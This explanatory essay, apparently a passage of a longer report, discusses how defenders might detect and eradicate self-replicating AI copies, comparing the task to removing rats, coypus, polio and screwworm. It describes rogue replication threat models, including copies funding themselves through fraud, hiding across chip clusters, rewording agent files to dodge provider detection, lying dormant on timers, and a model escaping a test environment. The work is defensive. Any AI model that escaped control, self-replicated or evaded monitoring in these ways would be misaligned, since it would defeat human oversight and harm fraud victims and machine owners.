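Internet providers are in the best position to help remove AI copies from household devices. 爱范儿 reports that Zhou and Freeman expect copies on such devices to stand out, because they would have to move gigabytes of weights and, if several devices shared a model, exchange data constantly. Providers can put an infected customer in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that leads only to clean-up instructions. In one study that 爱范儿 cites, 92 per cent of infections in walled gardens were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent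 when the provider did not notify the customer.

That difference could decide whether the population grows. If infections disappear at a constant rate, removing 92 per cent in 14 days with walled gardens means a removal rate of 0.18 a day, and removing 74 per cent without them means 0.096. A population that would double every five days without removals grows at 0.139 a day, so its reproduction number would be about 0.8 with walled gardens and 1.4 without them. But walled gardens alone would not stop a population that doubled faster than about every 3.8 days, and the estimate of 28 to 51 hours to set up a new device allows for doubling that fast.

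The calculation also assumes that providers everywhere identify every infected customer at once, which is very optimistic given what Asghari and colleagues found about Conficker. An AI copy with gigabytes of weights in permanent storage would also survive a restart, which often removes ordinary device malware.

### METR's estimate of a hidden population

In November 2024 the research organisation METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considered AI agents that earn money, acquire chips and hide from the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing very large. One possible source of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of that market. It thought this could support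 enough copies to do the work of thousands of people, possibly millions.

METR expected the authorities to have trouble shutting down such a population, because the copies could spread across many hidden clusters of chips. Finding one cluster would not necessarily reveal where the others were.

A rough calculation shows why escaped copies might be able to hide. Americans reported losing about $2.9 billion to business email compromise in 2023. Five per cent of that, $145 million, would rent about 8,300 H100s for a year at $2 an hour. Those would be about one in 1,800 of the world's AI chips, based on Epoch AI's figure. They would fill more than 1,000 separate eight-chip servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model.

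But the agents would have to turn stolen money into chips without attracting attention. Rohlf also discussed legitimate sources of income, such as freelance programming or finding software flaws for rewards, and noted that crime is more likely to attract police and security researchers. Either way, the agents would have to buy the chips from someone, and there are far fewer sellers of GPUs than victims of fraud. Governments could require those sellers to check who their customers are, much as banks must. The agents would also become easier to notice as they did more work, since each job or crime leaves records with outsiders.

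Copies that run on hacked machines would not have to earn money to pay for hardware. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm runs on machines it has broken into, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. METR's revenue estimate therefore does not limit how large a population of this kind could grow. But these copies would be more conspicuous than paying ones, because the owner of a hacked GPU server has a reason to find out why it is busy, while a cloud company that rents one to a paying customer does not.

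METR's more recent work concerns AI developers' own machines. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their best internal models and gave it private information about how they monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust against security measures. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

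These findings suggest that a model's size may not make it easy to find. The largest models would need terabytes of transfers and racks of chips to run anywhere else, but their developers' data centres already contain both the weights and the chips. A rogue deployment there would be one more group of agents among thousands that staff had started. Finding it would be difficult, but the developer owns every machine involved, so it could inspect or shut down all of them without anyone else's permission.

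### Agents that copy only a text file

Some agents can copy themselves without moving any weights. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became very popular in early 2026, connects a language model to tools and keeps it working on long tasks. Everything specific to an agent, such as its personality, instructions and notes, is stored in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The model usually runs on the servers of a company that charges for its use. To make a copy, an agent only has to rent a cheap server, install OpenClaw, upload its text files and connect to the model. The server doesn't need a GPU, and the text files are ten million times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

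Such an agent could use one of the world's most capable models from a machine that could never run it, but it would depend on the company that provides the model. Each time the agent calls the model, it has to send the company its instructions and an account of what it is doing. The company could search for text that the copies have in common and close their accounts, which would stop all of those copies at once, wherever their servers were. Defenders could not stop the Toronto worm this way. Guan and colleagues call such controls "structurally irrelevant" to it because it uses no company's service.

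The switch would work less well if the agents could avoid detection or change providers. They might use stolen accounts, reword their files so that no two copies matched, or split suspicious requests into harmless-looking pieces. A company would also have to distinguish them from the many agents that people run on purpose with the same software. Dozens of companies sell access to open-weight models, so an agent that could run on one of these models could switch sellers or use a model on a hacked machine.

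For now, the best models come from a few companies. If these companies acted together to close the accounts of AI copies that are stored as text files and run on their models, they could disable much of the population. They would not eradicate it, because the files would still be on rented servers, and any copy that got a new account could start again. Eradication would also require hosting companies to close those servers while they were still paid for and apparently harmless.

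### How fast the hardware advantage is shrinking

The most capable copies are the easiest to find because of the hardware they need, but the model size needed for any given ability keeps shrinking. In Palisade's results, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than the slightly older Qwen3.5-122B, which has more than four times as many parameters. This comparison slightly overstates the smaller model's efficiency, because the larger one uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token and so does less calculation. But total size matters more for finding machines that can run a model, and the smaller one fits on a gaming graphics card.

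Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing compared open-weight models on standard tests and estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months. At that rate, an ability that now requires a trillion parameters and a server with eight GPUs would need only 27 billion parameters in about 18 months, few enough to run on a gaming computer. In about two years it would need 8 billion, few enough for a phone.

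That is probably too fast for self-replication. Developers tune small models to do well on standard tests, and small models do worse at long tasks, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. In Anthropic's tests, models with 30 billion parameters or fewer had this trouble. Access to a stronger model didn't help them, because they often failed to identify what to ask it. If the model size needed for the relevant abilities shrinks half as fast as test scores suggest, the same change would take about three years for gaming computers and four for phones. For any fixed level of ability, defenders will therefore probably lose their hardware advantage within one and a half to three years.

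Zhou and Freeman's forecast is shorter because it starts from a lower level of ability. They found that small models gained 13.7 points a year on an index that combines many tests, and they extended that trend to predict that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. An index of general ability may not predict how well a model breaks into devices, so the date could easily be wrong by a year.

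A large model could also shorten the wait by spreading a smaller model. Air and colleagues point out that it might train a small model to imitate it or substitute an existing one, as Claude did in their experiment when it installed Qwen. The smaller models would be less capable than the system that released them, but they might still be a problem long after defenders had shut that system down.

By the time a gaming computer can run a model as capable as today's best, data centres will presumably run much better ones, which defenders can use. But a model that is years behind still threatens a removal campaign if it is good enough to keep spreading. Once such a model fits on machines that nobody monitors, defenders can no longer clear the data centres and expect the remaining copies to die out.

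## Finding the last individual and proving that none is left

If some AI copies survived on machines that nobody monitors, defenders would have to find them one by one and then decide when to stop looking. People who remove animals from islands have faced both problems for decades. Each of the last few animals usually costs far more to remove than the earlier ones did, because the survivors are scattered and tend to be the ones that avoid traps.

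*Detection parameters for managing invasive rats in urban environments* simulated baiting in 1,475 hectares of Wellington, New Zealand, starting with about 400 rats. With 5,913 bait stations, 50 metres apart, about 60 rats remained after 1,000 days, and no run eliminated them all. With 23,595 stations, 25 metres apart, at least 96 per cent of runs did. Removing all the rats therefore took four times as many stations as removing 85 per cent of them.

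### A rat with a radio collar

In November 2004, University of Auckland PhD student James Russell and New Zealand's Department of Conservation released one male Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. They wanted to know whether the usual methods for removing dense populations would catch a single animal. The rat wore a radio collar, so they knew where it was.

Once the rat had settled down, they set up 15 stations across its home range, each with a baited trap, a flavoured wax tag for it to gnaw and a tunnel with an ink pad to record its footprints. They ran the stations for eight nights, and for the last three they also surrounded its den with traps baited with salmon and salami. The study's *Supplementary Methods* note that the rat stayed near the stations every night and probably came across them. Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* reports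 that every attempt to detect or catch it failed, including a search with trained dogs.

The rat's radio signal disappeared after ten weeks. Droppings containing its DNA then turned up on another island, 400 metres away across open water. Eighteen weeks after its release, the rat finally entered a trap baited with penguin meat.

This rat may have been unusually wary, but the survivors of a long trapping campaign are likely to be wary too. The experiment also shows that locating an animal and catching it are separate difficulties. The researchers could easily locate this rat at first, but their devices neither caught nor recorded it.

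### Successes and failures on islands

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, collected 1,550 attempts to remove invasive vertebrates from 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. They report 1,081 successes and 146 failures, a success rate of 88 per cent. The rate was 82 per cent on inhabited islands and 73 per cent for mice. The 88 per cent figure leaves out unfinished campaigns and 167 in which the animals disappeared but later came back. Counting those 167 as failures would lower the rate to 78 per cent. Spatz and colleagues also warn that people often don't report failures.

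The largest successful rodent eradication was on South Georgia, in the South Atlantic. Helicopters dropped poisoned bait on about 1,000 square kilometres of the island in three stages, in 2011, 2013 and 2015. Rats could not cross the glaciers that divide the island, so they could not return to a cleared area from an untreated one. GSGSSI's *Eradication Projects / Rats & Mice*, a page from the territory's government, reports that more than two years after the last baiting, a team spent six months searching with three trained dogs and over 4,600 devices such as chew sticks and tracking tunnels. They found no sign of rodents, and the island was officially declared rodent-free in May 2018.

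There had been one alarm, in October 2014, when staff found signs of a rat in fresh snow three and a half years after the baiting around the main base. Two ships had docked within days of the discovery, so the rat had probably come ashore from one of them. Staff quickly spread bait for a kilometre around and never found another trace of the rat. Dogs still inspect ships and cargo for rodents.

On Gough Island, also in the South Atlantic, a similar operation against mice failed in 2021. Samaniego, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Detections of house mice on Gough Island approach zero within days*, report that detections on ten cameras near the research station fell from 9.6 per camera to zero by the fourth night after baiting. Two mice appeared in a cave in July but stopped coming on the night of the second bait drop. Nobody then detected a mouse for five months, until a camera set up to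 monitor birds recorded one on 11 December.

Those five months were weaker evidence of success than they seemed. The team had taken in its cameras on 4 August and did not set up the bird cameras until 3 December, and the cameras covered only a small part of the 6,500-hectare island. Andrew Callender, who led the project, told BBC News that "where there is one mouse there are likely to be more mice" (*Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice*). Further trapping confirmed that there were more.

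An attempt to eradicate mice from Midway Atoll, in the Pacific, failed in 2023, and specialists met that November to work out why. Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, report that they could not identify a single cause. Slugs on Gough and cockroaches on Midway had eaten a lot of the bait, so some mice may not have found enough. Mice on both islands had also learned to eat live seabirds and may have preferred them to cereal pellets. Springer and colleagues add that many campaigns plan for success and collect too little data to explain a failure.

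An eradication campaign can still succeed if survivors are found early. On Lord Howe Island, off Australia, rats turned up in 2021, two years after the main operation. National Geographic reports that staff put a grid of bait stations around the area, caught about 100 rats and have detected none since.

### Paying trappers to finish

Britain eventually eradicated its coypus, South American rodents that had escaped from fur farms and were damaging crops, river banks and wild plants in eastern England. A first campaign began in 1962, when there may have been 200,000 of them. In WISEArchive's interview *A life with introduced animals*, Simon Baker, who worked on the later campaign, explains what went wrong. Trappers started at the edges of the coypus' range and moved inwards, leaving the best breeding habitat until last. They missed a few animals as they advanced, and others moved out from the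 centre into the cleared areas. The very cold winter of 1962–63 probably killed 90 per cent of the coypus, which made the trapping look more effective than it was. The campaign stopped when numbers were low, and the population grew again.

Before the government tried again to eradicate coypus in 1981, researchers showed on a 30-kilometre stretch of river that trappers could remove almost all of them. This time the campaign sent most of its 24 trappers wherever they were catching the most animals for their effort, so that numbers fell at a similar rate everywhere.

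But trappers who caught the last coypu would put themselves out of work. Paying them for each animal would not have solved this. Hassall & Associates' *Economic Evaluation of the Role of Bounties in Vertebrate Pest Management* (1998) found that hunters often treat such payments as a regular income and keep enough animals alive to maintain it. Fraud is also common. According to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates, the government rejected a member of Parliament's proposal for a bounty on coypus, citing its experience with squirrels and foxes in the 1950s.

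The government instead offered the trappers a bonus of three years' pay if they eradicated the coypu within six years. After that the bonus would shrink every day until the campaign's tenth year. *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) estimates that there were about 6,000 adults in 1981 and almost none by spring 1987. Officials later judged that the last viable population had died out in April 1987, a few weeks after the six-year mark, and the trappers received nearly the full bonus.

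This arrangement gave the trappers a reason to announce success too early, so the campaign needed an independent check. A separate team put out small rafts baited with carrots and looked for tooth marks and droppings. Trappers had to check each trap every day, but the rafts needed checking only about every two weeks, so a few people could cover a large area.

The minister of agriculture ended the campaign in January 1989 but told Parliament that no one could "claim with certainty" that the coypu was extinct in Britain (Hansard, 1989). That November a member of the public reported another coypu, and the team caught an old male in December. It was one of three lone males found after April 1987.

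A campaign against AI copies would have similar incentive problems. A security company that charged for each machine it cleaned would lose income as the copies became rare. Paying it for removing every copy would be better, but only if somebody else decided when none were left.

### Calculating the chance that none is left

No number of empty searches can prove that an area is clear, but we can calculate the probability that it is. Ecologists call this calculation "proof of absence". Let p be the probability, before searching, that there are no survivors, and let q be the probability that one search finds survivors if there are any.

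There are two ways for n searches to find nothing. Either none is left, which has probability p, or there are survivors and every search misses them, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q)^n. The probability that none is left is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n)

Suppose searchers think there is an even chance that they have succeeded (p = 0.5) and that each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding any survivors (q = 0.3). Ten searches would all miss them with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.028. After ten empty searches, the probability that none is left is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028), or about 97 per cent.

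The answer is much lower if the searchers have overestimated q.

| True chance that one search finds survivors | Probability that none is left after ten empty searches | Empty searches needed to reach 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 10 |
| 10% | 74% | 33 |
| 3% | 58% | 115 |
| 1% | 53% | 346 |

The rat on Motuhoropapa shows how badly this can mislead. If the researchers had not known it was there, and had assumed a 30 per cent chance of detecting a rat each night, eight nights without a detection would have made them about 95 per cent sure that the island was free of rats.

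The formula also assumes that searches fail independently. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that any survivors are ones the method can never detect, such as rats that ignore every trap. If searchers start from an even chance that none is left, no number of empty searches can raise that probability above 91 per cent. To get higher, they would have to try another method, which is one reason to use dogs as well as chew sticks.

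A search is also more likely to detect survivors when there are more of them. If it has a 3 per cent chance of finding any particular animal, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 but only a 3 per cent chance of finding a lone survivor. Teams that have poisoned an island's rodents therefore often wait, sometimes for two years, before they declare success. By then any survivors should have bred enough to be noticeable.

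Researchers can measure q by testing searchers on targets whose locations are already known. *Field quantifications of probability of detection and search patterns* tested dogs that search for yellow crazy ants, and put the chance of detection at around 80 per cent for one assessment of a site. Researchers can also estimate q from the campaign's own records of how much effort it took to find each animal. Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues (2010) used such data in *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* to estimate how many cats remained. This method can mislead because the records describe only the animals that people caught, and those still at large may be harder to find.

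### When to stop looking

On Santa Cruz Island, also in California, hunters killed 5,036 feral pigs in a campaign that cost $5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed* reports that the island's owners kept monitoring after the last confirmed death and into the next year before announcing success. *Quantifying eradication success* (Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison, 2009) uses this campaign to study how managers can decide whether a pest they no longer detect is gone.

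Even with a good estimate of that probability, somebody has to decide how high it must be before the search stops. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, object to arbitrary thresholds such as 95 or 99 per cent. Writing about weeds, whose seeds can lie in the soil for years, they call certainty "fanciful". They propose stopping when the expected cost of more searching exceeds the expected benefit.

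In the example above, the chance that survivors remain after ten empty searches is still about 2.7 per cent. An eleventh search would have a 30 per cent chance of finding any survivors that remain, so its overall chance of finding anything is about 0.8 per cent. It is worth doing if finding survivors now, rather than after they have multiplied, would save more than about 120 times the cost of the search. If it would save 1,000 times the cost, the searchers should stop after 16 empty searches. Higher stakes therefore add few searches, provided that q really is 30 per cent.

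When nobody can estimate q, the dates of past sightings may help. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* takes this approach. Suppose people reported ten sightings in a year and none in the following six months. If the sighting rate had not changed, the chance of all ten falling in the first 12 of those 18 months would be less than 2 per cent. The population has therefore probably shrunk or disappeared, unless the survivors have become harder to see or people have stopped looking.

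Many campaigns wait for a fixed period without a detection before declaring success. The northern giant hornet, a large Asian species that attacks honeybees, was found in Washington State in 2019, when a homeowner discovered a dead one. Government entomologists trapped live hornets, attached radio tags to them and followed them to their nests. Eradication required three years of surveys without a detection, according to the Washington Invasive Species Council's *Northern giant hornet*. The Washington State Department of Agriculture and the US Department of Agriculture declared the hornet eradicated from the United States in December 2024.

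The three-year rule suits the hornet's life cycle. Colonies last only one season, and new queens start new nests each spring. A queen that escaped the searchers in the first year would probably have left many descendants by the third, and people would have had three seasons to notice them. For a species that could stay inactive for ten years, three years without a sighting would be much weaker evidence that none was left.

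### Searching for AI copies

AI copies have no fixed life cycle, and what a search could find would depend on what they were doing.

| Kind of search | A copy that is spreading | A copy that is running but not spreading | A dormant copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring networks for break-ins and large transfers | Good chance of detection | Little to detect | Nothing to detect |
| Monitoring processor use | Detectable, but may look like normal work | Detectable, but may look like normal work | Nothing to detect |
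| Scanning disks for weights | Detectable unless disguised | Detectable unless disguised | Detectable unless disguised or on a machine that is off |
| Reports from victims and owners | Likely | Only if it causes trouble | None |

Of these methods, only disk scanning could find a dormant copy, and it would require access to the disk. If defenders scanned ten million machines and one in a thousand legitimately held the same model, they would have to investigate 10,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a single copy.

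Nobody knows q for any of these searches. Defenders could estimate it by hiding harmless test copies on machines and counting how many the searchers found, much as Russell released a rat with a collar. This would be worth doing before an emergency, but the result would apply only to copies that hide in the same way as the test ones. A copy that evaded a scanner once by disguising its files would probably evade it every time, so repeated empty scans would add almost no evidence that it was gone. Defenders would learn more by combining methods that fail for different reasons.

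Surviving copies that kept spreading would be easier to rule out than rats. Even if they doubled only every five days, a few months of good monitoring would probably reveal them. That would be an uncomfortable wait if the model was dangerous, but far shorter than the two years that island eradication teams allow for rodents.

Waiting would reveal nothing about dormant copies. A rat has to eat every day and dies within a few years, and even buried seeds eventually rot. But a copy could set a timer, shut itself down, and use no power or network traffic until the timer went off. While it was off, it could not respond to anything, and the machine's owner might wipe the disk. Such losses would slowly reduce the number of dormant copies. If they disappeared at 37 per cent a year, the rate at which Conficker infections declined in the median country, 1,000 copies would take about 15 years to shrink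 to one.

British officials could declare the coypu eradicated even though a few old males might still be alive, because males alone could not start a new population. A single AI copy could start one if it still found machines to spread to, so defenders would have to count even one dormant copy as a failure. But they would have almost no chance of finding that copy until it became active.

They might still reasonably end the active search, as the minister did in 1989, and rely on monitoring to catch any copy that started spreading again. Even if no dormant copy existed, they would have reason to keep monitoring because private parties could still hold stored weights. South Georgia uses dogs to inspect arriving ships for the same purpose, and the 2014 rat suggests that it is very important to notice a new arrival while there is still only one.

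## Places that cannot or will not take part

Searchers can check only the places where someone lets them work. A disease that survives in one country can return to all the others, so a global campaign fails if a single government can't or won't finish the job. For years, the polio campaign has been unable to eliminate the disease from the same two countries. The campaign against the New World screwworm, a flesh-eating fly, stopped at the edge of South America and relied on a barrier that has since failed.

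### The weakest link

Economists call eradication a "weakest link" problem because the result depends on whichever country does least. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* models it with the vaccination threshold 1 − 1/R. The disease disappears from the world only if coverage is above the threshold in every country.

The last infected country may also have the least reason to finish eliminating the disease. It has to clear its own territory, but much of the benefit goes to other countries, which can then stop vaccinating. It is also less likely to import the disease, since its neighbours no longer have it. Suppose finishing would cost this country $50 million and save it $30 million, while saving other countries $200 million. It would need at least $20 million from the others to finish, which they could easily afford. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*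 identifies this as one of the two most likely situations. In the other, each country would finish if it could be sure the rest would too, so credible promises might be enough.

Eradication can be hard to fund even when it is worth far more than it costs. Barrett puts the benefits of smallpox eradication at about 90 times its cost, yet all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. Some infected countries had more urgent problems. *Towards the endgame and beyond* gives the example of Ethiopia, where the circulating smallpox was mild and famine was a much bigger threat.

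### Polio

In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The virus was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year, most of them young children, in more than 125 countries. Vaccination has since cut cases by more than 99 per cent, and two of the three types of wild virus have disappeared. India had its last case in 2011, and in 2020 WHO's African region was certified free of wild polio. Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026) reports that Pakistan's cases fell from an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025.

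Pakistan and Afghanistan are the only countries where wild poliovirus has never stopped circulating. The table shows how little progress they have made recently. The 2025 figures are from *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026).

| Year | Pakistan | Afghanistan | Elsewhere | Total wild cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
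| 2024 | 74 | 25 | 0 | 99 |
| 2025 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 52 |
| 2026 so far | 10 | 42 | 0 | At least 52 |

The nine cases elsewhere were in Malawi and Mozambique. They came from a strain that had travelled from Pakistan to Africa, which had just got rid of the wild virus.

The governments of Pakistan and Afghanistan both say they want to eradicate polio, but vaccinators have often been unable to reach children. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden, which gave Pakistani militants a reason to call vaccinators spies. The next year, militant commanders banned polio vaccination in North and South Waziristan, and gunmen have since killed more than a hundred vaccinators and police officers guarding them. In 2018 the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in the parts of Afghanistan they held, and they stopped it again in 2024, when they ruled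 the whole country. Vaccinators can still work from mosques and clinics, but they miss many children that way, especially babies whose mothers cannot easily travel.

Polio is also much harder to detect than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so Pakistan's ten cases suggest about 2,000 infections. Health workers test sewage, which can show that the virus is in a city but not who has it.

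The oral polio vaccine itself causes some outbreaks. It contains weakened live virus, which can pass from a vaccinated child to others. This usually helps, because it immunises them too. But where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse. In 2016 the programme removed type 2, the cause of most such outbreaks, from the routine oral vaccine. But type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating in some places, and children born afterwards had no gut immunity to it. In 2020 it paralysed more than 1,000 people, several times as many as the wild virus did. Researchers have since developed a more stable version of the vaccine.

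Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports 42 cases in Afghanistan as of 23 October, which the authorities blame on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Imported virus is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pakistan's own cases have fallen, though returning families may well include many unvaccinated children. Eight of Pakistan's ten cases were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026), and the country plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children in mid-December.

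The polio programme currently aims to certify wild polio as eradicated by the end of 2027 and to certify that type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks have stopped by the end of 2029. The 2027 target looks out of reach, since certification normally requires at least two years without a detection. Missed deadlines have also hurt other campaigns. *Challenges to global measles eradication* reports that polio's cost overruns made donors reluctant to commit to eradicating measles, even though measles would in some ways be easier to eradicate.

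### The New World screwworm

The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its maggots eat the flesh around them. In the 1930s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), realised that the fly's mating habits were a weakness. A female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, all her eggs are infertile. Factories could breed millions of flies and sterilise them with radiation, and aircraft could then release them.

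Knipling worked through an example with a million wild females and a million wild males, in a population that would stay the same size if left alone. Two million sterile males are released in each generation. At first they outnumber the wild males two to one, so only a third of the females have offspring.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males for each wild male | Share of females that have offspring |
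|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 1 in 43 |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | 1 in 1,808 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | – | – |

Unlike most removal methods, releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the animals become rarer, because the same number of sterile males competes with fewer wild ones. The sterile males also find the last females, so people don't have to search for them.

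The method does have a threshold. If each fertile female would leave R surviving daughters, N wild females and S sterile males produce a next generation of

R × N × N/(N + S)

This is smaller than N only if N is less than S/(R − 1). If R is 5, for example, releasing 100 million sterile males per generation would shrink a population with fewer than 25 million wild females but fail against a larger one. The method therefore needs either to start early, while the population is small, or to have enough factories to produce more sterile males.

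A trial in 1954 cleared Curaçao of the screwworm fly within months, and by 1959 the fly was gone from the south-eastern United States. The United States declared itself free of screwworm in 1966, but flies kept crossing from Mexico, and in 1972 there were about 95,000 cases. The American government concluded that a shorter border further south would be easier to defend. Mexico was free of the fly by 1991 and Panama by 2006. The campaign stopped at the Darién Gap, the narrow strip of forest where Panama meets Colombia, and aircraft continued to release millions of sterile flies there every week. In the Dahlem terms this was elimination, with a permanent source of flies on the other side of the barrier.

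The barrier held for about 17 years. In 2023 Panama's cases rose from 25 to more than 6,500, according to Science News. Within about two years the fly had moved some 1,400 miles, to southern Mexico. Jeremy Radachowsky of the Wildlife Conservation Society told Ambrook that it had gone through Honduras "at a rate that's much faster than a fly can fly", and concluded that it was travelling by truck, in smuggled cattle. That would explain its speed, but not how it got past the sterile flies in Panama. Although the smugglers had no wish to spread screwworm, they had good reason to avoid the inspectors who might have found it.

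USDA confirmed the first U.S. case of the New World screwworm outbreak on 3 June 2026, in a three-week-old calf in Texas. The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026) reports 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by mid-November, 53 of them confirmed that month. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, puts the total for Central America and Mexico at more than 209,400 animals and 2,850 people.

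Davies (2026) reports in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage of sterile flies is now holding back the response. At the height of the original campaign, a factory in southern Mexico could produce about 500 million a week. It closed in 2012 because the remaining factory, in Panama, could produce about 100 million and the barrier needed far fewer. The closure saved money for a decade but left the region with only enough flies to hold a narrow barrier, not to clear Central America again.

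### Governments that keep samples

Some governments keep a germ after helping to eradicate it. In the mid-1970s, more than 70 laboratories held smallpox virus. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory, but investigators never established how the virus had reached her. Other laboratories then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and by 1984 only the American and Russian collections officially remained.

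In the 1990s the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying the smallpox virus still held by the United States and Russia, and it has repeatedly postponed it. The two governments argue that they need live virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case someone else has kept some. That possibility is hard to rule out. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and the virus in two of them was still alive. Destroying every vial might not be enough anyway, because the virus's genetic sequence is public. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA they had ordered by post.

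An influenza strain returned to general circulation in 1977, probably from a freezer. H1N1 influenza had disappeared from people in 1957, but it reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. The 1977 virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and it would have changed much more if it had been circulating all that time. Most researchers suspect either a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial that went wrong. The illness was usually mild and mainly affected people under about 25, who had been born too late to have much immunity. The virus's descendants circulated until 2009.

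The 1977 flu strain became more dangerous while frozen because a generation grew up without protection against it, not because the virus itself had improved. An old AI model might likewise become more dangerous in storage if people stopped defending against it.

### Protective hosts and protective states

"Bulletproof" hosting firms rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints from victims and requests from foreign police. But they still need other companies to connect them to the internet. In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a Californian firm that hosted the command servers of several large botnets, and the world's spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight. Spam returned to its old level within about four months because the botnets' operators found other hosts. Hosting firms can move too. The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, in July 2025, and by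 November was accusing it of using a company registered in Britain to evade the sanctions.

A host that its own government protects is much harder to close. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and Evgeniy Bogachev, the alleged operator of the Gameover Zeus botnet, has been free for more than a decade despite an American reward of $3 million. Researchers at the security company Fox-IT found that part of the botnet had been searching computers in Georgia, Ukraine and Turkey for secret government documents. Such documents have no obvious use in bank theft, which suggests that Russian intelligence was getting something in return for protecting him.

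But such protection depends on politics. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had done so at America's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and its cooperation with America on cybercrime largely ended.

The number of countries that would have to cooperate against AI copies depends on the size of the model. A few dozen governments could deny a very large model the data centres it needs. A small model that could spread from television boxes might survive in any country with internet access. Many of those countries' governments would be willing to help but, like Pakistan's, unable to reach every household.

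The other countries could try to block traffic from a territory that refused to help, much as sterile flies released at the Darién Gap kept screwworms from spreading north. But internet traffic doesn't have to pass through one narrow crossing. A copy in that territory could connect through a rented server in a third country, and its traffic would appear to come from there.

### RAND's exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to AI copies that had spread worldwide. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the senior members of the U.S. National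 Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half took place a week later in the scenario, after investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

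Participants wanted to respond differently depending on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, and a week of treating China as the attacker would have made that help much harder to get. Participants in all four runs therefore suggested setting up a private channel to the Chinese government in advance.

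They also disagreed about involving the public. Some wanted civilians to help, even by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. The two groups that discussed the question did not settle it.

Many participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real AI copies, because the scenario's designers decided that the agents would already be everywhere before anyone identified them. The exercise is better evidence about how Americans might make decisions in such a crisis. It can't show how China would respond, since all the participants played the American side.

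Some participants wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, so even a government trying to destroy the population might end up keeping some of it.

### What a state might want from AI copies

A government could have good reasons to study a captured copy, such as finding its weaknesses, testing ways to detect it and tracing where it came from. If the model had escaped from a foreign company, the copy would also contain weights that the company had spent heavily to produce and never meant to share. A rival government would be unlikely to delete them even if a treaty required it.

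Studying a copy on an isolated machine is compatible with eradication, as long as the copy stays there. But isolation can fail. Smallpox escaped from the Birmingham laboratory, and at least one AI model has already broken out of a closed test environment.

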